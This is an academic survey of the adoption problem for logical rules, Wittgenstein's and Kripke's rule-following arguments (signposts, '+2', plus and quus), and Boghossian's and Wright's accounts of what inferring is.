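Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, give up thesis 1. They think inferring is a skill that Harry could acquire from a coach who keeps telling him which conclusions to draw until he can draw them unaided. This seems true, but the coach teaches him by example and correction, and Kripke and Birman did not dispute that someone can learn to infer that way.

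### Applying a rule without inferring from it

The most direct response is to deny that Harry has to *infer* anything from the statement his teacher gives him. Boghossian and Wright (2024) take this line in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, using the example of a tennis player who decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second. He can surely act on this policy throughout a match without repeatedly inferring what it requires of him. They also argue more generally that if inferring is following a rule, and following a rule always involves inferring from it, then every inference needs another one before it and nobody ever infers anything. So anyone who thinks that people can adopt rules of inference and be guided by them must accept that some guidance isn't inferential. Boghossian and Wright admit that non-inferential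 guidance needs much more explanation than they give it.

Besson suggests that Harry could learn the rule as a pattern with blanks to fill in. An argument that fits the pattern has the same form as the pattern. Noticing this is like noticing that "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Oswald killed Kennedy" are built the same way, which most people can do without drawing a conclusion from premises. Universal instantiation is different because it takes you from a statement about everything to a statement about one thing, and those statements have different forms. On this view, lines 4 and 6 of Harry's reasoning aren't uses of universal instantiation.

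She also thinks that Kripke and Birman have the order of learning backwards. When someone asks Harry whether Alex talks, it may simply strike him that this follows from what he believes. After enough such inferences, he can generalise to the rule. This is a more natural account of how people come to know logical principles than one that starts with the principles, but it doesn't explain how someone could learn a rule by being told it. If it strikes Harry that Alex talks, he can already do what the lesson was meant to teach him. If he can't make that inference, recognising the pattern gets him only as far as line 6, and he must still draw the conclusion.

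Chudnoff uses ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition by J. R. Anderson and colleagues, to describe in more detail how a mind could apply a statement without inferring from it. The model's central mechanism compares the contents of a few short-term stores with a list of patterns, and carries out an action paired with a pattern that fits. A child working out 24 − 12 might have the pattern "the top digit is not smaller than the bottom digit" paired with the action of recalling the difference between the digits. The child would need universal instantiation and modus ponens to apply a general conditional, but Chudnoff argues that this pairing looks like one only because it is written in English. A pattern can fit or not fit, but it isn't true or false, as the if-part of a conditional is. Such mechanisms can work in devices and animals that have no thoughts with true or false contents.

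He therefore distinguishes the logical principles that a thinker may or may not follow from the laws of her cognitive architecture, the fixed mechanisms that all her thinking depends on. Suppose Harry has memorized a statement of universal instantiation and is considering whether "this raven is black" follows from "all ravens are black". One pairing leads him to recall the rule. A second, triggered by the recalled rule, gives him the impression that the conclusion follows, and he draws it. With practice the two pairings merge into one, and he no longer needs to recall the rule. Neither Harry nor any part of him makes an inference before he draws the conclusion.

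If minds work at all like this, Harry can apply a general statement to a case without using universal instantiation, and so he avoids the circle. Fairbank and Hlobil therefore count Besson and Chudnoff among those who reject thesis 3. But Harry needs to have the pairings before the lesson. The pairing that retrieves the rule responds to arguments that go from "for all x, A" to an instance, so his mind must already react to arguments of this form. He learns from the statement only that they are correct. Chudnoff also leaves open how the impression that a conclusion follows leads someone to draw it, since the Tortoise could have that impression and still decline to infer Z.

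### What Harry means by "all"

Boghossian and Wright think Harry has another problem, even if he can be guided by a statement without inferring from it. The statement of universal instantiation contains the word "all" or something equivalent. Harry has some understanding of "all", but not one that commits him to drawing conclusions about instances. If he reads the statement with that understanding, he will find no reason in it to start drawing them. If his understanding did commit him to drawing them, he would only be discovering a commitment he already had, not adopting one. The same goes for any logical word that one has to use in stating its own rules.

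One might doubt whether anybody could understand "all" and be unable to infer an instance from a universal statement. Boghossian and Wright reply that Harry, who lacks this ability, could still do reasonably well with judgements based on observation, such as "all the biscuits on the tray are chocolate fingers". Fairbank and Hlobil add that the doubt is awkward for anyone who wants to defend the view that people can adopt basic logical principles. If understanding the logical words requires reasoning in certain ways, it is hard to see how people could change their minds about these principles without changing what they mean by the words.

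Nava thinks that the new problem affects fewer words than Boghossian and Wright suppose, because one can state the rules for "not" by mentioning the word without using it. The problem remains for "all", "if" and "and". He also denies that a person needs the new understanding of "all" to learn from a statement that contains it. Suppose Irene instantiates general claims as everyone else does, except where a name stands for nothing, so she won't infer "Pegasus is made of matter" from "everything is made of matter". Some logicians recommend this restriction. She then decides to adopt the full rule, and accepts that if a universal sentence is true, so is the result of putting any name into it. Pegasus doesn't exist, but the *name* "Pegasus" does, so her restricted rule allows her to apply this statement to it. She learns that if "everything is made of matter" is true, then "Pegasus is made of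 matter" is true. Given that the first sentence is true, she can infer by modus ponens that the second is true, and then infer the second sentence itself.

This answer is convincing for Irene, who can instantiate most of the time, but it doesn't help Harry, who has no instances to work with.

### Adoption as practice

Irene can now reach the new conclusions, but only by inferring them from a statement of the rule. Nava doesn't yet count this as using the rule, because he takes an inference to be a single mental step. He compares her with a beginner at chess who knows how knights move. With a knight on b3, the beginner recalls the rule, checks that c5 is two squares up and one across, and concludes that the knight can go there. An experienced player just sees the move. For Nava, adoption begins when the learner can first reach the conclusions by inferring them from the statement, and ends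 when she can reach them in one step.

A statement of a rule can guide a learner through inference without starting Boghossian and Wright's regress of inferences. She needs to infer from the statement because she can't yet use the rule, and once she can, she no longer needs the statement. So it doesn't follow that every inference needs another one before it.

Nava lists six rules that the detour normally relies on: universal instantiation, modus ponens, the rule for joining statements with "and", two rules for the word "true", and an ability to handle descriptions of sentences such as "the negation of this one". The learner can start without having any of these in full, as long as she can handle a large and varied enough collection of cases. He argues that there is no minimum level of generality a rule must have for adoption to be possible.

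This matters for the dispute with Quine, because logicians who want to change logic mostly want to restrict or drop a rule. If learners needed unrestricted universal instantiation and modus ponens, restricting either would leave people unable to adopt new rules. On Nava's account, the restrictions logicians propose usually leave enough cases for learners to adopt new rules. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, had already argued that the problem doesn't arise for the rules at issue in these debates. According to Fairbank and Hlobil's summary, they think that anyone who speaks a language and can make basic inferences already knows how to substitute words into a pattern and reason with conditionals, which is enough to adopt any formal rule. Nava objects that applying the rule about knights isn't a matter of substituting words, because the rule is about pieces and squares.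 That looks like a reason to add to the skills we assume a learner starts with, rather than to doubt that she starts with some. Cohnitz and Nicolai also maintain that a Quinean can accept that some basic reasoning skills are unadoptable.

Nava concedes that a person without even a restricted version of the basic rules couldn't adopt them. He thinks such a person is irrelevant to any reasonable version of Quine's view, since nobody proposes to do without these rules altogether. He is probably right about Quine's view, but his concession leaves the core of Kripke's argument intact. Before anyone can use a stated rule, they must already be able to make some transitions in thought, including some transition from a general statement to a particular case. These transitions needn't be logical inferences if Besson and Chudnoff are right, or the same for everyone if Nava is right.

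Boghossian and Wright ask why Harry must already be able to apply the statement. Couldn't he acquire that ability from the statement itself, at the same moment as the ability to make ordinary inferences by the rule? They say that nobody in the debate had addressed this. It is a fair challenge to Kripke's argument as people usually present it, but Harry seems unlikely to acquire the ability this way. If he can't yet do anything with a general statement, hearing one might *cause* him to start instantiating, but he couldn't have started by following it, and adoption was supposed to exclude this kind of cause.

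Nava's account also depends on learners picking up the right pattern. The finite number of cases that Irene works through during her training fit infinitely many rules, and she has to learn only one of them. Nava answers that the sentence Irene accepted at the start settles which one. This assumes that Irene's understanding of the sentence already determines what it requires in cases she has never considered.

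## Wittgenstein's regress: a rule for applying every rule

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asks how a person's understanding of a rule could settle what the rule requires in new cases. The book consists of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an unnamed objector, which is one reason philosophers still disagree about his own view. They usually look for that view in remarks 138 to 242. Lane (2017), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, traces the discussion back to remark 85, which is about a signpost.

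### Signposts, tables and series

Walkers normally go where the pointed end of a signpost points. But nothing on the post excludes going the opposite way, or shows whether to keep to the road or cut across the fields. Putting up more posts wouldn't help, because a walker could read all of them backwards. Wittgenstein concludes that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and that this is an empirical matter. (In earlier editions he first says that it leaves *no* room for doubt. The editors of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (2009) explain that he had struck one letter out of the German typescript, which turned "no doubt" into "a doubt".)

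In the next remark, a builder's assistant has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. He has learned to read straight across, but someone else might read the table diagonally. The builder could add a diagram with arrows to show how to read it, but the assistant would then have to know how to read the arrows. So either the table was good enough without the arrows, or they need a diagram too.

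Mental pictures have the same limitation. Suppose someone pictures a drawing of a cube whenever she hears the word "cube", then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. This seems to conflict with the picture, but Wittgenstein chose the example because it is easy to imagine a method of projection that makes the drawing fit the prism. In remark 141, he argues that picturing the right method of projection as well, as two cubes joined by lines, would not help, because she could apply this schema in different ways too. He also says it makes no difference whether a picture is in her imagination or on paper.

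His best-known example, in remark 185, is a pupil who has learned to write series of numbers. Given the order "+2", he writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and he has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he has done, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got them all right. He naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

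The teacher may protest that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't deny it, but he says she need not have thought of this step when she gave the order. Even if she did, she didn't also think of writing 100,036 after 100,034. When she says she already knew what should come after 1000, she means something like "if someone had asked me, I would have said 1002". He compares this to a man saying he would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water.

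### The regress of interpretations

The pupil seems to lack the right interpretation of "+2", so the teacher could tell him to write the next number but one each time. But he might take that to mean skipping one number up to 1000 and three after that. She would then have to explain "the next but one" as well, and he could interpret her new explanation differently too.

The regress depends on these premises:

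1. People can apply any expression of a rule, whether it is a sentence, a formula or a picture, in more than one way.
2. To grasp which way is right, a person must attach an interpretation to the expression.
3. An interpretation is another expression of the rule.
4. Attaching an interpretation achieves nothing unless the person grasps the right way to apply it.
5. Nobody reaches the end of an endless series of interpretations.
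6. People do grasp rules.

If a person grasps a rule by attaching an interpretation to it, she also has to interpret that interpretation, because it is another sign that she could apply in different ways. The second interpretation needs a third, and so on. As Wittgenstein puts it in remark 198, an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". On this view nobody could follow a rule, and if drawing a conclusion is a case of following a rule, nobody could draw a conclusion either.

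Unlimited time wouldn't help an agent. Each interpretation relies on the next to settle how it applies, and the next has the same problem, so even an agent that had somehow attached all of them would have nothing that settled how to apply any of them.

Giving up premise 6 leads to the paradox in remark 201 that "no course of action could be determined by a rule". Any action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another. So if only interpretations connect a rule to actions, no action accords or conflicts with the rule, and the pupil who writes 1004 is neither right nor wrong.

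Someone might instead reject premise 3 and look for a special interpretation that nobody could misapply, a view Lane calls platonism. If this interpretation is something in the mind, a person still has to get from it to an action, and she can do so correctly or incorrectly. If it is an abstract object outside space and time, it is hard to see how it could affect what anybody writes after 1000. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about the idea that intuition guides the pupil at each step, like an inner voice. The pupil would have to know how to obey the voice, and if it could guide him correctly, it could also mislead him.

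Wittgenstein himself rejects premise 2 in remark 201. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. He proposes using "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. A walker who wonders what a faded signpost means may well interpret it in this sense, but most walkers just go where a signpost points. They have learned to react to signposts this way, and there is a custom of using them.

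He also describes what it is like to have no further interpretation to offer. If someone asks how I know how to continue a series, "my reasons will soon give out" (remark 211), and I will go on without reasons. In remark 217 he compares this to digging until one's spade hits bedrock, when one can only say "This is simply what I do". In remark 219 he adds, "I obey the rule blindly", just after a sentence about not having to choose. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 doesn't consider several options and pick one, but 8 can still be correct. His remarks are about the end of justification, and it doesn't follow that there is no difference between correct and incorrect steps after that point.

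The argument that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it is convincing, because otherwise each interpretation would need another, without end. But the argument doesn't establish what that grasp consists in.

### Following and conforming

Two walkers heading for the same village turn left at a fork. The first does so because the signpost for the village points left. The second hasn't noticed the signpost and turns left because she likes the look of the woods. Both do what the signpost requires, but the first is following a rule, while the second only conforms to it.

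In this example the two walkers would have behaved differently from each other if somebody had turned the signpost round. That can't be the whole difference between them, since a weathercock also turns with the wind without obeying it. When Wittgenstein explains going by a signpost as a trained reaction, his objector complains that he has described only a causal connection. Wittgenstein answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts.

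In remark 200, Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through all the moves of a game, even having the thoughts that normally accompany them. We would be inclined to say that they were playing chess. He then imagines two people yelling and stamping in an order that corresponds to the moves of a chess game, and asks what right we would have to call that a game. The example suggests that the moves and the accompanying thoughts are not enough to make it chess, though one could also conclude that the first pair are playing chess and that we are bad at recognising unfamiliar games.

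Appearing to be guided by a rule isn't enough either. In remark 237, a man moves one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws a second line. He watches the original line carefully and keeps adjusting the opening of the compasses with great precision, but nobody can find any regularity in his adjustments or learn to do what he does. Wittgenstein is inclined to say that the line isn't a rule for this man. Nothing the man did would count as a mistake.

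Conforming to a rule is also much easier than following it. Up to 1000, every pupil's answers conform to both the ordinary rule for "+2" and the deviant pupil's rule, but each pupil is presumably following only one of them. We can't settle which one just by asking them, because thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, as Wittgenstein writes in remark 202.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asked what makes it the case that somebody is following one rule and not another. He presented the problem as Wittgenstein's, though he said that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he put it. The version here follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

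Suppose Jones has done many additions, but none with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "+" for another function, which he calls quus. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Problem | Plus | Quus | Has Jones met it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
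| 20 + 30 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | Yes |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | No |

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. He also grants that Jones has a perfect memory and access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. He asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus by "+". The fact must also justify her answer, so that 125 isn't just a lucky guess about what she meant. If no fact makes it true that she meant plus, there was nothing for her to remember, and by the same reasoning nobody means anything definite by "+" now.

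This is a problem of underdetermination, which arises when the available facts fit more than one hypothesis. Wittgenstein's own series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 is another example. It fits the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 41 as the sixth number. It also fits

*n*² + *n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5),

because the product of the five brackets is 0 whenever *n* is between 1 and 5. When *n* is 6 the product is 120, so the sixth number is 161. One can construct such a formula for any finite list and any next number. No finite test, whether of a pupil or of a language model, can exclude all of them.

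Kripke's problem doesn't depend on a regress. Suppose that Jones has never interpreted a rule and simply answers as she has learned to. Her past answers still fit both plus and quus. A regress starts only if she tries to answer the sceptic by citing a further rule. She might say that she meant to put two groups of things together and count them. The sceptic will then ask what she meant by "count", since she may have used the word for something that matches counting only for small groups. Wittgenstein's answer in remark 201, that one can grasp a rule without interpreting it, stops this regress but doesn't yet show which function Jones grasped.

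### Dispositions

Kripke calls an answer to the sceptic straight if it identifies a fact that makes Jones mean plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the most discussed straight answer is that Jones means plus because she is disposed to answer addition problems with the sum. She had this disposition even before she came across 68 + 57, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. Kripke raises three objections to this answer.

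The objection from finitude is that some numbers are too long for Jones to finish reading before she dies, so she isn't disposed to give their sum or any other answer. If the sceptic redefines quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions equally well.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in much the same way. A glass on Earth could never reach Alpha Centauri intact, but it would break if somebody struck it there. Similarly, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if the dispositions she shows with small numbers could operate on large ones. Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails. We can imagine the glass at Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't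 mean she has the potential to be world champion.

A better reply might start from the small steps in a long calculation. When Jones adds two numbers in columns, each step only requires her to add two digits, with or without a carried 1. There are 200 such cases, and she can learn them all. Repeating these steps often enough would give the sum of any two numbers. But she isn't disposed to repeat them without limit, because she will eventually get tired and make a slip. The defender wants to say that the slips don't count, but then he has to explain what makes them slips. This may be why Jared Warren, who has tried to answer Kripke in terms of dispositions, concedes that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error.

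The problem of error is that people are sometimes disposed to get things wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and has made a mistake. But if he means whatever function matches his dispositions, then he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he has never made a mistake. Counting only his dispositions in ideal conditions, when he is alert and has time to check, doesn't solve the problem, because he might forget to carry even then. And if "ideal" means "such that he gives the sum", the theory has already assumed that he means plus.

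The defender can also point out that Smith would correct himself if he counted out two groups of 19 apples. This makes it more plausible that 28 is a mistake by his own standards, but it doesn't explain why his disposition to trust counting, rather than his disposition to trust his written sums, determines what he means by "+". A theory could give priority to whichever disposition he would keep after noticing the conflict, but some people would stubbornly keep the wrong one.

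Kripke's remaining objection is that dispositions concern what Jones will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. If she means plus, she ought to answer 125, even if she is tired and would answer 115. Many philosophers, including Boghossian in his later work, have denied that meaning is normative in this sense. The word "green" applies correctly only to green things, but it doesn't follow that anyone has an obligation to use it correctly. Kripke himself says only that Jones should answer 125 *if* she intends to accord with what she meant before, and a similar "should" applies to anyone who intends to catch a train. This objection therefore seems weaker than the ones about finitude and error, which require only that some answers be correct and others not.

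The error problem also affects the usual answer to regress arguments, which is that the regress ends in a competence. Smith's disposition not to carry would stop the regress just as well as Jones's disposition does, so anyone who calls Jones's disposition a competence must still explain why 125 is a success and 5 would be a failure. Kripke has similar reasons for rejecting the suggestion that Jones embodies the function as an adding machine does. Real machines are finite and can break down.

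He also considers the suggestion that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one hypothesis about what Jones means to another if there is a fact about what Jones means, but the sceptic doubts that there is.

### A state that nobody can reduce to anything else

Perhaps meaning plus is a mental state of its own kind, which would explain why it couldn't be found among dispositions, images and feelings. Kripke thought this view was hard to refute but found it mysterious, because a state of Jones's finite mind would have to settle the answers to infinitely many problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Crispin Wright has raised a related question about how Jones knows she is in this state. She can tell at once, without evidence, what she means by "+". But the state has no distinctive feeling, and, as with a disposition, whether she is in it depends on what she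 goes on to do in situations she hasn't thought about.

Wittgenstein also questions the idea of such a state. We can say that someone was depressed all day or has been in continuous pain since yesterday, but it sounds odd to say that she has understood a word continuously since yesterday. He asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. These points make it less tempting to think of understanding as something going on in Jones's mind, but they don't show that there is no fact about whether she understands.

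The best argument for a primitive state is that Kripke's sceptic may be asking for too much. He has shown at most that no fact described *without* mentioning meaning makes Jones mean plus. She could still mean plus, just as people can be in pain even if it is difficult to describe pain without mentioning feelings. This seems a reasonable defence of the claim that there is a fact about what Jones means, but it doesn't explain what understanding is or how a finite creature gets into such a state.

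### The community

Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf he offers a "sceptical solution", which is to accept that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded and try to show that people can do without one. As Weir describes it in *Wittgenstein on Rule Following*, we stop asking what would make "Jones means plus" true, and ask instead when people may properly assert it and what use this is to them. A teacher may assert that a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree with hers often enough. Such assertions are useful because, for instance, they help people choose a grocer who will count out five apples as they would.

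On this view, a person considered in isolation can't follow a rule incorrectly, since there are no other people's answers to compare with hers and whatever seems right to her counts as right. In a community, other people can correct her. This explains the difference between Jones and Smith, at least for numbers that people actually add.

The community is in the same position as Jones for larger numbers, because it is also finite and its past agreement fits both plus and a suitably defined quus. Wright (1984) accepts that the community does no better than a person with a private language if the question is whether meaning determines the correct answer independently of anyone's reactions.

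Lane presses the objection further by asking what the community's agreement consists in. If it consists in what people expect, the original problem returns, because we have to explain what makes their expectation one that the series will continue 2000, 2002, 2004 and not 2000, 2004, 2008. If it consists only in the noises and gestures with which people greet an answer, nothing makes today's nod an approval of the *same* thing as yesterday's. It might be part of the rule that in November "add two" calls for the answer "duck, duck, duck". Lane says he is criticizing the position philosophers usually attribute to Kripke, which he doesn't think is quite what Kripke meant.

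People also have to follow rules when they make claims about meaning. The sceptical solution replaces the conditions in which "Jones means plus" is true with conditions in which people may assert it. But these conditions have deviant versions too. Perhaps people may assert it when her answers match theirs until the end of this year, and when her answers differ from theirs after that. If the sceptic was right that no fact excludes quus, it is hard to see what excludes this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia develops an argument like this against any view on which statements about meaning don't state facts. George Wilson avoids it by taking Kripke's argument to refute only one conception of facts about meaning, on which a speaker picks out a standard in advance and ties her word to it. Critics have replied that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's alternative too.

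Wittgenstein gives agreement a more modest role. When his objector asks in remark 241 whether human agreement decides what is true and false, Wittgenstein answers that people say true and false things, and agree in the *language* they use. There would be no practice of calculating if mathematicians constantly fought over whether someone had followed a rule, but it doesn't follow that 68 + 57 is 125 because most people say it is.

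### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Kripke focused on the paradox in remark 201. His critics say he gave too little attention to the next paragraph, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on following a rule*, bases his reading on that paragraph. As Weir explains it, anyone who assumes that understanding is always interpretation must either accept the paradox or believe in a mythical last interpretation that nobody could interpret further. McDowell thinks Wittgenstein wanted to reject the assumption, so that we no longer have to choose.

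On this reading, a walker who has grown up with signposts can just see which way one points. The signpost explains why she turns left, and this explanation needs no support from a description of her movements that leaves out what the signpost means. Custom and training matter because people acquire this ability through them. McDowell doesn't think the community's reactions *determine* which way is right. If they did, he argues, how things are would depend on what we are inclined to say about them, which he describes as a kind of idealism.

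*Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes seriously the objection that McDowell's reading brings platonism back. If Jones's grasp of "+" covers every case without any interpretation, it seems to do what the mythical last interpretation was supposed to do. McDowell can reply that the platonist invented a special object to *explain* how people follow rules, whereas he only denies that their ability needs an explanation of that kind. This reply is fair, but it leaves him with little to say to anyone not already content with talk of grasping rules. Zalabardo (2003), in *Wittgenstein on Accord*, argues that neither McDowell's reading nor Kripke's is satisfactory.

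The pupil who writes 1004 doesn't interpret "+2" either. He has had the same training as the rest of the class, and he too can say that this is simply what he does. So not interpreting the rule can't be what distinguishes someone who has grasped it from someone who hasn't. McDowell would say that the other pupils have learned to see what "+2" requires and that this one hasn't. That is surely true, and it is a good answer to the regress. But a sceptic who asks what makes it true, in terms that don't mention what "+2" requires, will not get an answer.

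### Whether the paradox makes sense

Lane thinks it is a mistake even to call the premises of the paradox false. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker had argued that Wittgenstein presents an intelligible line of thought with false premises. On Lane's reading, Wittgenstein wants us to see that we never gave the premises a meaning. We notice that a rule stands there like a signpost, and then imagine we have discovered that every sign is dead until somebody interprets it. But we can't say what it would mean for all signs to be dead. Anyone who follows the thought to the end has to conclude that words have no meaning, but then the words stating that conclusion would have none either.

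This explains why trying to answer the sceptic directly is so frustrating, and it fits Wittgenstein's description of philosophy as the uncovering of plain nonsense. As an argument about the premises, though, it seems too strong. Mathematicians often derive an absurdity from a supposition that is false but makes sense, as when they prove that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one. Similarly, we understand the claim that grasping a rule always takes an interpretation well enough to work out what follows from it and to find counterexamples, such as the walker who sees which way to go. Lane would say that we only seem to understand it, and that this becomes obvious when we look back from the paradox. But the paradox is just as good a reason to think that the claim is false.

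Kripke's question also doesn't depend on the claim that signs are dead. His sceptic begins by granting that Jones's words have a meaning now, then asks which of two well-defined functions she meant by "+" last week.

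## Whether inferring is itself following a rule

Suppose it is a plain fact that Jones means plus, and that she follows modus ponens and not a deviant version of it. It is still unclear how a rule she has grasped leads her to a particular conclusion. Carroll's problem and Wittgenstein's meet here. Carroll's regress suggests that a reasoner needs something besides premises, and it is natural to say that she follows a rule. But following a rule seems to involve working out what it requires in the case at hand, which is itself an inference.

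### More than one thought causing another

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what inferring consists in. In his example, a woman wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and picks her shoes accordingly. Boghossian contrasts her with a habitually depressed man. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", this directly causes him to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

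The depressed man isn't making an inference, even though the cause is direct. Philosophers had mostly worried about roundabout causes. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. Requiring a direct cause would rule out Plantinga's case but not the depressed man's.

Boghossian's diagnosis, adapted from Frege, is that the man doesn't take his first thought to support the second. Under the taking condition, a thinker infers only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The premises needn't actually support it, so bad reasoning can still count as inference. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible and not just rash. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an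 ordinary person who doesn't know the proof can't infer it from them in one step, however reckless she is. Boghossian thinks this is because she can't take the axioms to support it.

### Belief, intention or disposition

Children seem to reason without beliefs about their inferences, such as the belief that their premises justify their conclusion. This counts against the obvious suggestion that taking is a belief of this kind. In Boghossian's example, Luke is looking for Drew in a game of hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke may have no concept of a premise or of justification.

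A simpler belief would be that if it rained, and the streets are wet if it rained, then the streets are wet. This is the kind of hypothetical that the Tortoise had Achilles write down, and treating it as a premise starts Carroll's regress. Calling it a background belief instead relies on the notion that the account was meant to explain, because a background belief differs from a premise in that the thinker doesn't base her conclusion on it. The woman would presumably also need a good reason for the background belief. Even if she had one, it is hard to see how the belief could justify her conclusion unless she inferred from it that her reasoning was valid. Boghossian thinks that replacing the belief with an intuition, a state in which it *seems* that the conclusion follows, avoids some of these problems but not the last.

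Perhaps, then, the woman intends to follow a rule. Boghossian compares this to a policy of answering every email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. Someone with this policy treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, which is a kind of taking. A general rule would also explain how people can reason about things they barely understand. If you learn that a Malament–Hogarth spacetime has no Cauchy surface, and that x is such a spacetime, you can confidently conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what either term means.

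But the policy is general and each email is particular. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, spells out the regress that he and Boghossian raised again over Harry, in which inferring is following a rule and following a rule involves inferring. For the email policy, it runs:

1. To follow the policy, a person infers from it that she must answer this email.
2. To make that inference, she follows a rule of inference.
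3. To follow that rule, she infers from it that she may draw the conclusion in step 1.
4. To make this further inference, she follows a rule again, and so on.

Nobody reasons like this, and unconscious mechanisms couldn't do it for her either, because a finite number of them can't finish an endless series of inferences. Wright also considers a state that represents only the inference at hand, so that the thinker needn't apply anything general. But people can make any number of new inferences, just as they can understand any number of new sentences. They would seem to need to derive each specific state from something general, and that would be another inference.

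If following modus ponens is only a disposition to believe the conclusion on accepting the premises, nobody has to apply a rule and the regress doesn't start. But the depressed man also has a disposition to go from one thought to another, and this account doesn't yet explain why the woman's inference is any more her own than his gloomy thought is his. Boghossian adds that following modus ponens is supposed to explain why she has the disposition, and a disposition can't explain itself. The account also leaves it unclear what would make an inference mistaken, which was the problem with Smith, who always forgets to carry.

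*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the intention view by proposing a built-in mental mechanism that responds to the structure of what people represent. When an email arrives, the mechanism would take someone from her policy to an answer without a further inference. Its operation counts as inferring because it belongs to a basic practice of making inferences. This resembles Chudnoff's suggestion about how Harry could apply a rule, and it would stop the regress. But on its own the mechanism only makes one state cause another, so the practice has to account for the whole difference between inferring and association. It isn't obvious how a practice could make a transition something that *she* does for a reason.

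### Blind reasoning, and rule-following as a primitive

Boghossian had earlier held that our most basic inferences are blind but blameless. The circle he found in 2003 led him to conclude that a thinker can be entitled to use modus ponens without being able to justify it. She is entitled to it because reasoning this way is part of having the concept "if".

This answers the question of what justifies an inference, and assumes that we know what inferring is. Boghossian now thinks that the taking condition threatens this answer. If the woman concludes that the streets are wet because she takes her premises to support that conclusion, then the meaning of "if" explains how she reasons with the word, so how she reasons with it can't explain its meaning. A defender of blind reasoning could drop the taking condition and keep the earlier theory, but would then need another way to distinguish the woman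 from the depressed man.

Boghossian (2012) concludes that following a rule may be primitive, meaning that nobody can analyse it into anything else. If so, a thinker wouldn't need a separate step of representing modus ponens and working out what it requires, and the regress wouldn't start. His main argument is that the analyses fail and that he has no idea how to do without the notion of reasoning.

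Boghossian also argues that rational agents need reasoning that they are aware of from start to finish. If a conclusion just came to you with a feeling that it was right, he says, you would have to ask whether to endorse it, and to answer that you would have to lay out the reasoning behind it. This requirement is too demanding, because the reasoning that checks the first conclusion has its own steps, and you would also have to check any of those that just came to you. To stop the regress, Boghossian needs steps that don't require a check, and if there are such steps, it isn't clear why the first conclusion couldn't have been one of them.

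If rule-following is primitive, then describing basic inference as a competence that people exercise without deliberation is true but explains very little. We could define that competence only as the ability to follow rules of inference, which is what we wanted to understand.

### Inferring without taking

In a later paper, Boghossian himself says that the inference about the wet streets seems to involve no state of taking, though an adult would be capable of one. Wright thinks we should give up the taking condition. Even its defenders have to accept that at some point a thinker moves from one state to another, in a way that suits the contents of those states, without a further state of approving the move. If they accept this for the step from a rule to its application, they have no good reason to deny it for the inference itself.

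He suggests instead that a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts some premises and, for that reason alone, moves to accept the conclusion. Someone who comes to believe in God partly because he wants to go to heaven hasn't inferred that God exists.

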